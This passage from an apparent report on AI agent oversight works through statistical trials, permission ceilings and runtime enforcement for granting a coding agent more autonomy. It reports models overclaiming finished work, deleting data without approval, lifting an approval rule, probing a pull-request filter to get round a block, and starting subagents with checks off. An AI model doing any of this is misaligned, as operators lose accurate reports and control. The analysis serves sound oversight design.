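A strict rule can also reject a good agent. Jarmak recommends a power analysis, in which the team calculates beforehand how many cases it needs to detect a difference that would change its decision. Suppose the manager would accept an agent that makes false claims in 1% of cases but reject one that does so in 5%. Under each rule in the table, the second agent has less than a 5% chance of passing.

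| False claims allowed | Cases needed | Chance that an agent with a 1% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

With 59 cases and no false claims allowed, the company would reject the acceptable agent almost half the time. With 124 cases, it could allow two false claims and still reject the bad agent just as often. For a bound of 1%, the company needs 299 cases with no false claims or 473 with one.

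At 20 pull requests a day, collecting 299 cases takes about three working weeks. Finding an agent that can pass may be harder. In the sample from Yang and colleagues, 37% of reports contained a false or unsupported claim, and an agent with that rate would have about a 1% chance of writing even ten clean reports in a row. The company's rule covers only claims about testing and delivery, so its agent might do better.

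### Allowing for the checker's mistakes

Suppose the company uses FaithDetector, the model-based checker from Yang and colleagues, on one claim from each of 299 merges. In their test, it caught 86.98% of false or unsupported claims and flagged 2.24% of sound ones.

Missed false claims loosen the bound. If the checker catches a share *s* of the false claims, it will catch one in a share *sp* of all cases. A record with no detected false claims limits *sp*, not *p*, to 1%, so

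*p* ≤ 0.01 / 0.87 ≈ 1.15%.

The company could restore the 1% bound by checking 343 cases instead of 299. This modest increase is enough only if the checker catches false claims in the company's reports as often as it did in public coding sessions. If it caught only 60% of them, the rate for the simpler prompt in the same study, the bound from 299 cases would be about 1.7%.

The company could measure the checker's catch rate by planting false claims in copies of its own reports. If the checker caught 87 out of 100, its true catch rate could still be as low as 80%, so the cautious bound would be about 1.25%.

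False alarms are a bigger problem. An agent that makes 299 true claims would trigger an average of 299 × 0.0224 ≈ 6.7 false alarms and have about a 0.1% chance of triggering none, so a rule of "no alarms" would block almost every honest agent. Even with 59 true claims, the chance of no alarms is 26%.

The company could tolerate some alarms and correct for them. If *f* is the share of true claims that the checker flags and *a* is the overall share of claims flagged, then

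*a* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

With seven alarms in 299 cases, the upper bound on *a* is about 4.35%, which gives an upper bound on *p* of about 2.5%. The agent may have told the truth every time, but the alarms make the evidence for that much weaker.

It is better to have a person investigate each alarm. At five minutes each, seven alarms take 35 minutes, while checking all 299 claims by hand would take about 25 hours. If the person correctly finds that all seven claims are true, the record again has no confirmed false claims and the bound returns to 1.15%.

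The calculation also assumes that the checker is equally likely to miss any false claim. If the checker can't judge claims about PDFs, its average catch rate is misleading, and the agent could make false claims about PDFs in every report without any of them counting against its record. The planted claims should therefore include every kind of claim that matters for merging.

### When cases are not independent

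The 3/*n* rule treats cases as independent, each with the same chance of a false claim. Claims from the same report aren't independent, because an agent that misunderstands a task may get several of them wrong. The reports in the FaithDetector test contained an average of 5.76 scored claims. Yang and colleagues kept the claims from each report together when they estimated the uncertainty in their results because of this dependence.

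At 5.76 claims per report, 299 claims would come from only about 52 reports. If the claims in each report were always all true or all false, the company would have only 52 independent cases and a bound of 5.6% instead of 1%. The sample rule therefore counts merges, and treats a merge as clean only if all its required claims are true. The checker then has to read about 1,700 claims, and a person has to spend a little over three hours clearing about 39 false alarms.

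Separate tasks can also share a cause of failure. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank. It ran in shadow mode, alongside the bank's normal process, and handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A later simulation exposed a faulty rule that dropped the accent marks from Vietnamese names. No number of names without accents would have revealed the fault. The invoice company would have the same problem if its agent mishandled one time zone and none of the 299 cases involved that time zone.

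The rate also has to stay the same. Jarmak notes that a record describes one combination of model, instructions and harness, so the count restarts when any of them changes.

Repeated attempts also weaken the test. An agent with a false-claim rate of 5% has a 4.8% chance of passing one set of 59 cases. If the company tries again with 59 new cases each month, the chance that the agent passes at least once in a year rises to 45%. The test is even weaker if the company waits for any run of 59 clean cases, because this agent will produce one after about 390 merges on average. The Digital Apprentice checks window after window, so an operator who uses it needs to account for the repeated chances to pass.

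One solution is to fix the number of attempts in advance and make each one stricter. With four attempts, requiring 86 clean cases each time keeps the total chance of promoting the 5% agent below 5%.

### Easy tasks and missing proposals

A large sample doesn't help if it leaves out the difficult work. Suppose 280 of the 299 clean merges corrected spelling or layout and only 19 changed how invoices calculate tax. For the tax changes alone, the upper bound is about 15%. The company could restrict the new permission to spelling and layout, or collect enough tax changes to judge them separately. Otherwise an agent, or a manager who wants faster merging, could build a good record by choosing easy tasks.

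Jarmak warns that counting only actions that went ahead leaves out the proposals that failed. Suppose the agent proposed 339 merges, and 299 went through with no false claims. The other 40 were rejected or abandoned, and six of those contained a false claim about testing. Counting only the completed merges gives a false-claim rate of zero, with an upper bound of 1%. Counting all the proposals gives 1.8%, with an upper bound of about 3.5%. The company therefore has to register each proposal when the agent makes it, and keep it in the count even if a reviewer rejects it or nobody answers.

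Claims the checker can't settle can hide false ones in the same way. If 30 of 299 merges contain such claims, the other 269 support a bound of 1.1%, but only if the unsettled claims are no less reliable than the rest. In the worst case, all 30 merges contain false claims and the rate is 10%. The rule can limit the number of unsettled cases and send any beyond that limit to a person. Limiting how often the agent may report that it is unsure, by contrast, could push it to guess.

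### Actions too rare to count

Some actions happen too rarely for this method. If the agent restructures the customer database twice a month, collecting 59 cases takes about two and a half years, and collecting 299 takes more than twelve. The company will almost certainly have changed models by then and restarted the count.

Jarmak would permanently require human approval for irreversible actions that could do widespread damage. In Jarmak's view, the local record can't justify wider permission for such actions, even if every attempt so far has gone well.

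The company could rehearse the change many times on a copy of the database. This would reveal some faults and might make the approver's job easier. But 300 successful rehearsals are much weaker evidence than 300 successful changes to live databases, because the rehearsals would all use the same copy, and any difference between that copy and the live system would affect every one of them.

### Withdrawing a permission

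Weber and Taneja require a person's approval for promotion but not for demotion. The system lowers a skill's state automatically when the correction rate passes a limit or the inputs look too unfamiliar. The agent has to meet all the promotion conditions again and get a new authorisation to regain the higher state. Khan and Kumar K S also propose automatic demotion, for example when a model upgrade leads to more unchecked work. Requiring approval only for promotion makes sense for merging, since an unnecessary demotion only brings back the approval step, while a late one lets faulty code reach customers.

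The company can demote the agent only if it keeps checking the agent's work after the promotion. Once nobody reviews each merge, the correction rate can fall simply because nobody is making corrections. Suppose the agent's false-claim rate rises to 10%. If FaithDetector reads one merge in five, the company would catch the first false claim after about 57 merges on average, or nearly three working days. If FaithDetector reads every merge, this would take about 12 merges.

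A single false claim shouldn't be enough to demote the agent. An agent with an acceptable false-claim rate of 1% would have one caught about every 115 merges, so it would lose its permission roughly every six working days. Weber and Taneja use a rate so that ordinary variation doesn't keep changing the agent's permissions. If the company demotes the agent for three confirmed false claims in a block of 100 merges, an agent with a 1% rate has about a 6% chance of demotion in each block, and one with a 10% rate has a 99% chance.

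Some events justify demoting an agent the first time they happen. An agent that suspends the approval rule, as one did at Bashi AI, has exceeded its permissions, and the company can take away its merge permission without first estimating how often this happens.

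## Permission ceilings and what a clean record cannot show

Suppose the invoice company's agent completes 299 cases without a false claim and the manager lets it merge alone. The calculation behind that number holds only if the agent keeps behaving as it did during the trial. But the new permission changes the agent's circumstances, so its trial record may be a poor guide to what it does next.

### Why good conduct may not carry over

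During the trial, a person decided on every merge and could correct a mistake before other work depended on it. After the promotion, the agent builds on its own unreviewed changes, so a small error can spread, and even an honest agent could do worse than it did in the trial.

Some abilities can't be tested in advance. Zhang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that an agent can't show that it handles a deployment tool safely until somebody lets it use one. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of an agent that trades with simulated money. Good results may show that the agent respects its limits, but they are weak evidence of how a real market would react to its orders.

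An agent might also behave well because good behaviour leads to promotion. The table uses invented starting probabilities to show what a clean trial reveals about this motive.

| Kind of agent | Probability before the trial | Chance of 299 clean cases | Probability after 299 clean cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, with false claims in 5% of cases | 50% | About 2 in 10 million | Almost 0% |
| Honest before and after promotion | 49% | 100% | 98% |
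| Honest only until promotion | 1% | 100% | 2% |

The trial almost rules out the careless agent, which is useful. But an agent that is honest only until promotion leaves the same record as one that stays honest, so the odds between them remain 49 to 1 however many cases the company collects. If *R* is the record, *S* the strategic agent and *H* the honest one, then

P(*S* | *R*) / P(*H* | *R*) = [P(*R* | *S*) / P(*R* | *H*)] × [P(*S*) / P(*H*)],

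and the factor in the first brackets is 1.

This problem can arise without the agent planning it. Shajari notes that an agent able to tell an evaluation from real operation may behave differently in each, so genuine, current evidence can still be too favourable. Shajari suggests also requiring evidence to be representative of the work ahead, but has not built or tested this. Neither paper measures how often agents behave this way.

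The company can make the trial more like ordinary work and keep checking the agent after giving it more permissions. Those later checks can detect a change in behaviour only after it has started. Where even one bad action would be unacceptable, the company needs a limit on the agent's permissions that doesn't depend on its record.

### A ceiling that evidence cannot raise

In Zhang and Zhang's proposal, a person sets a *permission ceiling* when authorising the agent. Evidence can raise or lower the agent's permissions within that ceiling, but only a new authorisation from a person can raise the ceiling itself.

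At the invoice company, the ceiling might cover opening pull requests and merging invoice code, with only the right to open pull requests active at first. If *B* is the set of effects the ceiling allows and *Q*ₜ is the set proposed for the agent at time *t*, the active set is

*P*ₜ = *Q*ₜ ∩ *B*.

Suppose a good record leads the company's software to propose letting the agent merge invoice code and payment code. Payment code is outside *B*, so only the invoice permission becomes active. Adding a permission or exchanging one for another requires evidence, but removing one does not.

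A monitor outside the agent then compares each requested action with the active permissions. The guarantee follows from a chain of sets:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ *P*ₜ ⊆ *B*.

The evidence doesn't appear in this chain. If every record of good conduct turned out to be worthless, the agent still couldn't exceed *B*.

The guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the monitor does not underestimate any action's effects. In addition, a helper agent may receive no more authority than the agent that created it, and no agent may alter the monitor. The agent at Bashi AI that lifted the approval rule broke this last condition.

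### The negative result on earned authority

Now suppose the company sets up a ladder instead. The agent can earn the right to merge invoice code with 299 clean cases, payment code with another 299, and deployment of any program with 299 more. Zhang and Zhang's method for finding what such a scheme guarantees against a hostile agent works like this:

1. Start with what the agent may do now, which is to open pull requests.
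2. Ask whether any conduct possible with that permission would unlock another one. Honest work on 299 cases would unlock merging invoice code, so add that permission.
3. Repeat the question with the enlarged set. Payment code follows, and then deployment.
4. Stop when no available conduct unlocks anything new.

Zhang and Zhang call the result the escalation closure, which includes everything the agent could earn, however unlikely it is to try. Here it contains the whole ladder, so a hostile agent that behaves well for 897 cases can then deploy anything. The ladder delays that agent, but the most it can eventually do is the same as if the company had allowed deployment on the first day.

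Independent records don't solve this. GitHub's records can stop the agent from faking 299 honest merges, but the agent can still earn the promotion by actually making them. Zhang and Zhang explain that the value of the evidence depends on whether the agent can bring it about, which can't be determined just by knowing who wrote it.

A gate can guarantee more if every route to a dangerous permission requires something the agent can't bring about. Zhang and Zhang mention a person's signature, an outside attestation, a calendar date and an evaluation that the agent can't run on itself. The requirement must also not have been met already. For example, requiring a manager's signature adds no protection if the manager has already signed a general approval for payment code.

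The company's rule requires the manager's written authorisation, but if the manager signs automatically at 299 cases, the agent can get the signature through its record alone. The signature is a separate condition only if the manager can refuse despite a perfect record, for instance because the company couldn't survive a bad merge.

From this result, Zhang and Zhang derive the *separation obligation*, which requires each authorisation to fix a limit at the start that no signal used as evidence for promotion can raise. A system that meets the obligation keeps its guarantee even if an attacker controls all the evidence. If a system does not meet it and the agent can produce the evidence for each stage, the guarantee at every stage is only as strong as at the highest stage the agent can reach. If such a system removes all limits at its top stage, it therefore guarantees no limit at any lower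 stage.

A promotion rule that at most lets an agent merge invoice code meets the obligation, provided no later rule extends it automatically. The record is still useful below that ceiling because it helps keep permissions from agents that would mishandle them. The ceiling limits the damage if the record is misleading.

### What the guarantee costs in usefulness

Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing the ceiling. A high ceiling guarantees little, while a low one interrupts useful work. For example, if the ceiling were set at invoice code, an agent with thousands of clean merges would still have to wait for approval to correct one word in the payment code.

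A safe monitor also has to overestimate what the agent could do, because an agent that can run programs can combine its permitted actions in countless ways, and no program can always work out every possible result. The monitor will therefore sometimes stop harmless work.

Permissions below the ceiling tend to accumulate too. Once the agent has earned one, nothing requires the company to take it back, so the agent may end up permanently at the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang suggest revoking permissions that the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. This reduces the harm an ordinary mistake could do, but it doesn't strengthen the guarantee, because the agent can earn the permission again in the same way.

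The paper is entirely formal, so nobody yet knows how often a system would suspend permissions after harmless changes or how often people would have to authorise the agent again. Zhang and Zhang propose measuring both.

### Authority that lasts only as long as its evidence

Shajari's design, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), also has a fixed ceiling, and Shajari credits Zhang and Zhang with the closest earlier structure. ACCA adds rules for deciding which evidence still counts. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

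Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ),

where *X*ₜ is the present state of the agent and its surroundings. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and has not expired, and applicable if present conditions match those it was collected under. A signed test of last month's model can be perfectly valid and not apply to this month's.

Evidence that passes both tests supports claims such as "this agent reports its tests accurately". A policy then converts those claims into permissions, up to the ceiling. Two companies with the same evidence can reach different decisions because their policies differ.

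The agent may ask for more authority, and its work may supply evidence, but it can't decide whether the evidence is sufficient, because it would then be granting itself that authority. Shajari recommends getting the evidence from protected logs, hidden tests, human review or other sources the agent doesn't govern. This is a weaker requirement than an independent record, since the company may still run all of those sources. It also doesn't prevent strategic good conduct, because an agent can do well on a hidden test for the wrong reasons.

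When evidence is no longer valid, ACCA recalculates the agent's permissions. If they change, the system increases a version number called the authority epoch. Every approved action carries the epoch in which it was approved. Suppose the agent gets permission for a merge in epoch 7, and the merge waits in a queue. The evidence then lapses, and epoch 8 no longer allows the agent to merge. When the queued merge reaches the enforcement point, the system refuses it because its epoch is out of date.

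Shajari tested a prototype with an open-source trading program and a simulated broker. In one scenario, the market moved into conditions that earlier evaluations had not covered. The agent and its tools had not changed, and its evidence was as valid as before, but that evidence did not apply to the new conditions. The system cut the agent's order limit from $10,000 to $1,000 and withdrew its permission to trade with real money, then restored both when the market returned to its earlier conditions. Under a more tolerant policy, the same market change left the agent with a $5,000 limit and permission to trade with real money. Changing a dashboard's colour theme did not affect the agent's permissions, as intended. The system also rejected an order that had been approved before the agent's authority was reduced, and the order never reached the broker.

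These tests show that the software follows its rules. Shajari wrote the design, the prototype and the scenarios, and has patent applications pending on related work. The tests fed each change directly to the system, so they don't show whether it can detect a change on its own. They cover an agent losing and recovering authority but not rising from a low starting level, which is the case closest to a promotion gate.

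Automatic lapses also create a new weakness, because someone who wants to disrupt the company could repeatedly make the agent lose its permissions by faking signs of trouble. Shajari suggests requiring corroboration for ambiguous signs but still acting at once on a confirmed breach.

### After a change of model, prompt, tools or harness

When the company changes its agent, the old record remains valid evidence of what the old agent did, but only part of it may apply to the new one.

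| Change | What still counts | What the company has to establish again |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | The repair rate for changes that people approved, and tests of GitHub's merge settings | How often the agent makes false claims, how often its changes need repair, and how well the checker catches this model's false claims |
| A prompt that asks for shorter reports | Evidence about access controls and logging, which the prompt doesn't affect | What the agent now leaves out, and how often its claims are false |
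| A tool for viewing finished invoices | The record on claims about tests, if a sample shows no change | Whether its claims about PDFs are accurate, and what it could do with the customer data it can now read |
| A harness update that changes logging | Past verdicts that rested on GitHub's records | Whether the new log captures every tool call, and whether the agent behaves differently under the new harness |

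Jarmak's stricter rule would restart the count after any such change. Even a small change of wording can matter, as it did when Guo and colleagues told agents to be honest about failures. But 299 cases take about three working weeks, so an agent whose model changed every two months would spend about a third of its time requalifying.

Shajari describes less drastic options. The company can keep only those permissions whose evidence still applies, or keep all of them if the old tests explicitly covered this kind of change. Otherwise, it can return the agent to supervised work until it has new evidence. Supervised work is the safest choice for a new model, because almost everything the company knew about the agent's honesty came from the old model.

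Zhang and Zhang propose that the company list in advance the changes that would leave an authorisation in force, which they call the *transition envelope*. Any change outside it suspends the authorisation before the next protected action, even if the agent's permissions remain below the ceiling. The envelope might allow corrected spelling in the prompt but not a new model provider. Suspending the agent whenever any file changes would catch everything but stop a lot of harmless work. Checking only the list of tools would miss a new model, a new prompt or a weaker approval rule.

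Some changes are easy to overlook. An agent with a lasting memory might read a comment in the issue tracker and save it as a rule for future work. Its model and tools are the same, but a stranger may now influence what it merges. The agent can also move from testing code to releasing it, where mistakes have much greater consequences, without any technical change. A model provider may also replace the model without telling its customers, and the company then won't know that its evidence has lapsed.

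### Enforcement at the point of action

A ceiling works only if something outside the agent enforces it. An instruction in the prompt isn't enough, because the agent may ignore it. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) also treats checks inside the agent's own program as weak. Such checks can fail along with the agent, and the team that wants the work finished can change them.

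Oswal and Cadeddu describe their company Aurite AI's system, in which an agent must request permission before each action. At the invoice company, the agent would ask to merge a particular version of pull request 231 into the main branch. The enforcement service would check which agent was asking, which files the change touched and whether the current policy allowed it. General access to GitHub wouldn't be enough, because whether the merge is safe depends on these details. The service identifies the agent from its secure connection, so the agent can't pass itself off as someone else in the text of its request.

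The service refuses any action that no policy permits. This rule, called *deny by default*, matters because nobody can list in advance everything a model might try. The operator can also see from a refusal what the agent attempted. Oswal and Cadeddu keep one log entry for each type of unknown action, so that an agent that keeps retrying can't fill the log. They record the names of the action's settings but not their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are sensitive.

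The agent's credentials expire within minutes, so a stolen or forgotten one soon becomes useless. Expiry alone is too slow to stop a fast agent, such as the one at Bashi AI that merged seven pull requests in under a minute. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore have the service check a kill switch before every action, so that withdrawing permission takes effect on the next request.

There is a short delay between the check and the action, so if the manager withdraws permission just after the service approves a merge, GitHub may still complete it. Shajari explains that only the system making the change can prevent this, by checking that the permission is current as part of the same operation. Revoking permission after a merge can prevent later merges but can't undo the completed one.

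The monitor can also make decisions based on outdated information about the agent. Zhang and Zhang describe a harness that loads a new network tool without updating the monitor. The agent then requests to run its tests, which is allowed, but the test program sends its output to an outside server. The monitor approves the request because it looks like a local test, and the agent can repeat this indefinitely. The harness therefore has to report every tool change to the monitor before the agent can use the new tools.

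Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that every action has to wait for a decision, that each agent needs extra software beside it, and that the agents stop working if the enforcement service fails. An hour's delay in merging is usually better than an hour of merging without limits. They report that the main parts run in private pilots but give no measurements of how well those parts work.

Public descriptions of other systems often leave out where somebody or something could stop an action. Of the 63 papers and documents Shi and DiFranzo examined, only 6 clearly described this, while 40 clearly described how software controls an agent's access to tools.

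### How harmless permissions combine

A promotion rule that treats each class of action separately can miss what the permissions allow together. Suppose the company lets the agent read finished invoices so that it can check their dates. After a clean trial, the company then lets it merge changes to the invoice web page. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but the agent can now copy customers' details onto a public page. Neither trial tested for this, because the agent never had both permissions at once.

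Zhang and Zhang give a similar example, in which an agent that can read files and send data over a network can leak a secret. Their guarantee doesn't prevent this because it covers each effect separately, not the movement of information between them, and reading the file and sending a message may each be within the ceiling. Preventing the leak requires software that tracks where sensitive data goes.

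Changes can combine in the same way. An agent might be allowed to add a software library and to edit a configuration file, and the two changes together could open a network connection that neither would open alone. Zhang and Zhang call this compositional drift and regard it as the main problem their model leaves open. Adding a library can also be risky by itself, because some installers run whatever program the library contains.

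Ten permissions form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so the company can't run a separate trial for each combination. It can instead start from the outcomes it most wants to prevent, such as publishing customer data, and look for any set of permissions that would make them possible. It should repeat this whenever it adds a permission, even a read-only one.

Splitting the work between agents helps only if they can't pass the dangerous material to each other. Shajari leaves the problem of several agents combining their permissions to future work. The company could give a separate checking program read access to the invoices, but no network connection and no ability to merge code. If that program returns only "correct" or "incorrect" for each date, the merging agent gets the answer it needs without seeing the customers' details.

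## What laboratories, operators and standards bodies do now

Several organisations already use parts of a permission gate. AI developers test for false completion claims before they release a model, one research group keeps its approval steps until it has evidence for removing them, and standards bodies are drafting rules for logs and approvals. None of the practices described below covers the whole sequence, from checking an agent's report to giving it more permissions, though a company could be doing all of this without publishing it.

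### False completion claims in Anthropic's system cards

AI developers often publish a system card when they release a model, a document that describes how they tested the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a score for false completion claims, which Anthropic defines as claiming that a task is "complete, successful, or verified when it is not."

Anthropic scored Opus 5 on about 3,200 test sessions. In each one, an AI model plays the user and sets up a situation, such as a coding job in Claude Code on an isolated computer, and Opus 5 responds. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, then reads the session and scores Opus 5 on several dozen behaviours. Anthropic found that Opus 5 misled users about as often as three other recent Claude models, or less often. It had improved most in avoiding deliberate deception, mentioning important facts and disclosing its own bad or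 lazy work.

An operator can't convert these scores into an error rate. The judge scores almost every session on every behaviour, even when the session is about something else, so a low average may mean only that few sessions gave the model an opportunity to falsely claim success. Anthropic recommends using the scores mainly to compare models. Opus 5 also had the lowest share of misleading reports in OverclaimBench, but its reports were still misleading for 59% of the reviews it left incomplete.

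The two tests also count different things. Under Anthropic's definition, an agent that says it has finished because it mistakenly believes so makes a false completion claim. The definition may not cover an agent that fails to mention files it hasn't read, although that agent would do worse on Anthropic's separate measures for important omissions and undisclosed lazy work. A company that chose a model by its false completion score alone could miss such omissions.

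People who used Opus 5 before its release noticed problems that the scores don't show. Anthropic's own staff complained of overconfident claims, some based on data the model had made up, and often followed by theatrical retractions. Outside users reported the same, and said it sometimes did less than they had asked. Anthropic also reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes. The clearest concerning pattern was that the model stated final answers more confidently than its reasoning justified. In one episode it wrote to itself, "Check sample 1 quickly mentally: trust," and then submitted a program it had never run.

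In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it completed a task, but it accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A company that upgraded from Opus 5 to get more accurate reports could end up with an agent that is easier to talk into merging code without approval.

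### Unverified claims from subagents

Before publishing the Opus 5 card, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the section on whether Opus 5 behaves as intended. Mythos 5 could read many of Anthropic's internal Slack channels, and Anthropic asked it whether the draft fairly reflected the discussions there.

Mythos 5 reviewed a draft section about Opus 5 and found no misrepresentations in what it checked, but it reported two main shortfalls. The draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, although internal reports and early measurements suggested that Opus 5 can pass those agents' claims to users without verifying them. The draft also understated how often internal measurements showed Opus 5 making confident claims and later withdrawing them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable, revised the section and plans to include tests with several agents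 in future.

Anthropic in effect checked its own report against internal records, much as an operator would check an agent's report. The check was not independent, because Anthropic chose the reviewer, wrote its instructions and decided which records it could read. It still revealed an omission in the draft.

Operators may find a relayed claim hard to recognise because it looks like any other sentence in the final report. If one of the invoice agent's subagents reports that all the date tests pass, the main agent may write "all date tests pass" without having seen any test output. The evidence pointer for that claim therefore has to lead to the test output, because a pointer to the subagent's message would only show where the main agent got the claim.

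### Models that work around approvals

The Opus 5 card also introduces a measure called approval-gate bypass, which covers actions a model takes without required human approval. Opus 5 scored better than the comparison models or within the margin of error of them.

Opus 5 did not always follow approval rules. In one test session, the instructions required the user to confirm any deletion in the current turn of the conversation, and earlier approvals didn't carry over. Opus 5 considered this rule in its reasoning, but treated the user's earlier request to "clean up the batch" as sufficient authorisation and deleted 120 jobs. A control outside the model, like those Oswal and Cadeddu describe, could have blocked the deletion regardless of what the model concluded.

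Anthropic found further cases when it monitored its staff's use of the model. In one, a program that screens pull requests had wrongly blocked one from an early version of Opus 5. The model ran a copy of the program, fed it smaller and smaller pieces of the pull request until it found what had triggered the block, and worked around it. This pull request may have been harmless, but an agent that can run the check any number of times could get around a correct block in the same way.

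Anthropic found that, in rare cases, Mythos 5.1 worked around broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started subagents with permission checks switched off. Zhang and Zhang's guarantee requires, among other conditions, that a subagent have no more authority than the agent that created it, and switching off the checks breaks that condition.

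According to Anthropic, such cases make up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is normally a single response from the model, and a coding task can take many. If a task took 100 completions, a rate just under 0.01% could still affect almost one task in 100. The operator therefore has to convert the figure to a rate per task before comparing it with a limit such as five failures in 299 merges.

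A clean trial record can't show whether a model can tell a test from real work, but the Opus 5 card also contains evidence on this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, showed Opus 5 pairs of samples, one with real usage data and the other an artificial copy, and asked which was real. Opus 5 chose correctly 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.7. It mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of the institute's main test sessions.

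This ability doesn't show that the model behaves worse when nobody is testing it, but the institute concludes that it can't be confident that good test results represent behaviour in real use. The invoice company's trial has an advantage here because it uses the company's own pull requests, which contain fewer artificial details for a model to notice.

### Overclaiming in OpenAI's reports

In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI estimates misbehaviour by cutting off real conversations with an older model partway through and having the new model continue them. A judge model then labels the new responses. Because the requests come from real users, the method is less artificial than testing with invented scenarios.

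OpenAI predicts that in ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, will misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. This estimate is rough. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from those in actual use by a factor of 1.5, slightly more than the predicted change. Comparing one simulation with another should cancel part of this error. OpenAI also compared many behaviours without adjusting for apparent changes that arise by chance.

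OpenAI simulated its own employees' coding work, using another model to imitate the tools with a copy of the code as it stood at the time. When a judge compared a real session with a simulated one, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 42% of the time. A perfect imitation would have reached 50%.

OpenAI graded the severity of misbehaviour in these sessions from 0 to 4. It lists overclaiming success among the behaviours that are usually low in severity. Its main chart covers severity 3, meaning actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The chart therefore omits most ordinary overclaims.

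Deciding whether to give an agent more permissions requires a different scale, because a false claim about testing can matter more to that decision than a visible mistake that someone corrects the same day.

GPT-5.6 Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes the rates as low, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the longest bar on the chart at about a quarter of a percent of coding tasks. At the invoice company's pace of 20 pull requests a day, that rate would mean about one such event every 20 working days, although the company's work may differ a lot from OpenAI's.

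Some of the cases combine a harmful action with a false report. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to claim that an equation had been computed and verified, though it knew this had not happened. When a user challenged the claim, the model found that the program had been given the expected answer. OpenAI considers it important for users to supervise the agent during long coding tasks.

OpenAI's tests also show that a checker has to read the final report as well as the model's reasoning. In tasks with unreliable tools, GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning often noted that a tool wasn't working, and sometimes included a plan to disclose this. Its final answer could still present unverified work as finished. A monitor that read only the reasoning missed these cases because the misleading part was in the final answer.

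After GPT-5.6, OpenAI extended its monitoring, and it now checks for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools. This takes significant computing power. Operators need similar checks after giving an agent more permissions, but they can use OpenAI's results in permission decisions only if OpenAI shares them. OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

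### PegasusAI Studio keeps its approvals

A group of American universities applies the principle behind the gate most directly. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents help scientists run large computations on shared machines by writing the programs, submitting them and repairing them when they fail.

Studio has three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only answers questions and proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it makes changes itself but needs confirmation for riskier ones. At "autopilot", it needs no confirmation.

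| Action | Does the agent need approval? |
|---|---|
| Reading logs and documentation | No |
| Editing files in the user's project folders | No |
| Running routine commands that change something | Yes, unless the user has switched this off |
| Writing anywhere else in the user's home folder | Always |
| Submitting a computation to the shared machines | Always |

The Studio team always requires approval for writes elsewhere because they could change the agent's own permission settings. This prevents the agent from lifting its approval rule the way an agent at Bashi AI did.

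Thareja and colleagues have not moved any class of action to autopilot. They give resubmitting a computation after a repair as an example of an action that might move, but they first want evidence that agents can do it reliably without human correction.

Studio collects this evidence from failed computations. For each one, it records whether the user asked the agent for help, whether anyone reran the computation and how the rerun ended. After the rerun, it asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. Because the record begins with the failure, attempts that users abandon can stay in the count. This avoids counting only the actions that went ahead, a mistake Jarmak warns about.

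When an agent fixes a failed computation and submits it again, the scheduling software, not the agent, records whether the new run finished. In one case, a user was reconstructing images of the black hole M87, and two runs failed because three of the four software packages they needed had not been built properly. With the user's approval, the agent rebuilt the packages, tested that each one loaded and resubmitted the computation. All 55 jobs then finished, less than an hour after the first failure.

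This evidence would support a decision about repairs, but it reveals little about the agent's honesty. An agent could give the wrong cause for a failure and still suggest an edit that happens to fix it. The run would succeed, the user would answer that the suggestion worked, and nobody would record the false explanation. To use Studio's data in the gate described in earlier sections, the team would also have to check the agent's claims and decide how many confirmed cases are enough.

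Some of the records a checker needs may also be missing. Studio stores the details of an agent's commands only for users who agree to it. Agents also submit work under the user's own identity, so they can never do more than the user is allowed to do. But this means the scheduler records an agent's job as the user's, and a checker needs a second record to tell them apart.

Studio is also new. Thareja and colleagues had collected no user feedback when they wrote the paper, and most users so far are its developers and collaborators who already know the underlying software. They don't claim that any institution has put it into production. Keeping the approvals is the cautious choice, but they haven't yet tested whether the evidence can justify removing them.

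### Permissions changed without a trial

Individual users can widen an agent's permissions without collecting any evidence. Nolan describes how Matt Shumer, an investor, ran GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safety restrictions than normal. The agent worked alone for more than an hour and deleted almost all the files on his Mac before he stopped it. Bruno Lemos, a developer, said the same model had wiped his company's live database and only later reported that its tests had deleted the data. OpenAI acknowledged the problems and said it was working on them. These two anecdotes can't show how people usually grant permissions or whether they grant more with experience.

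Some operators examine their agents' records. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions. She concluded that the tool had become lazy, for example by cutting its reasoning short and choosing the easiest action over the best one. Anthropic attributed the change to several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

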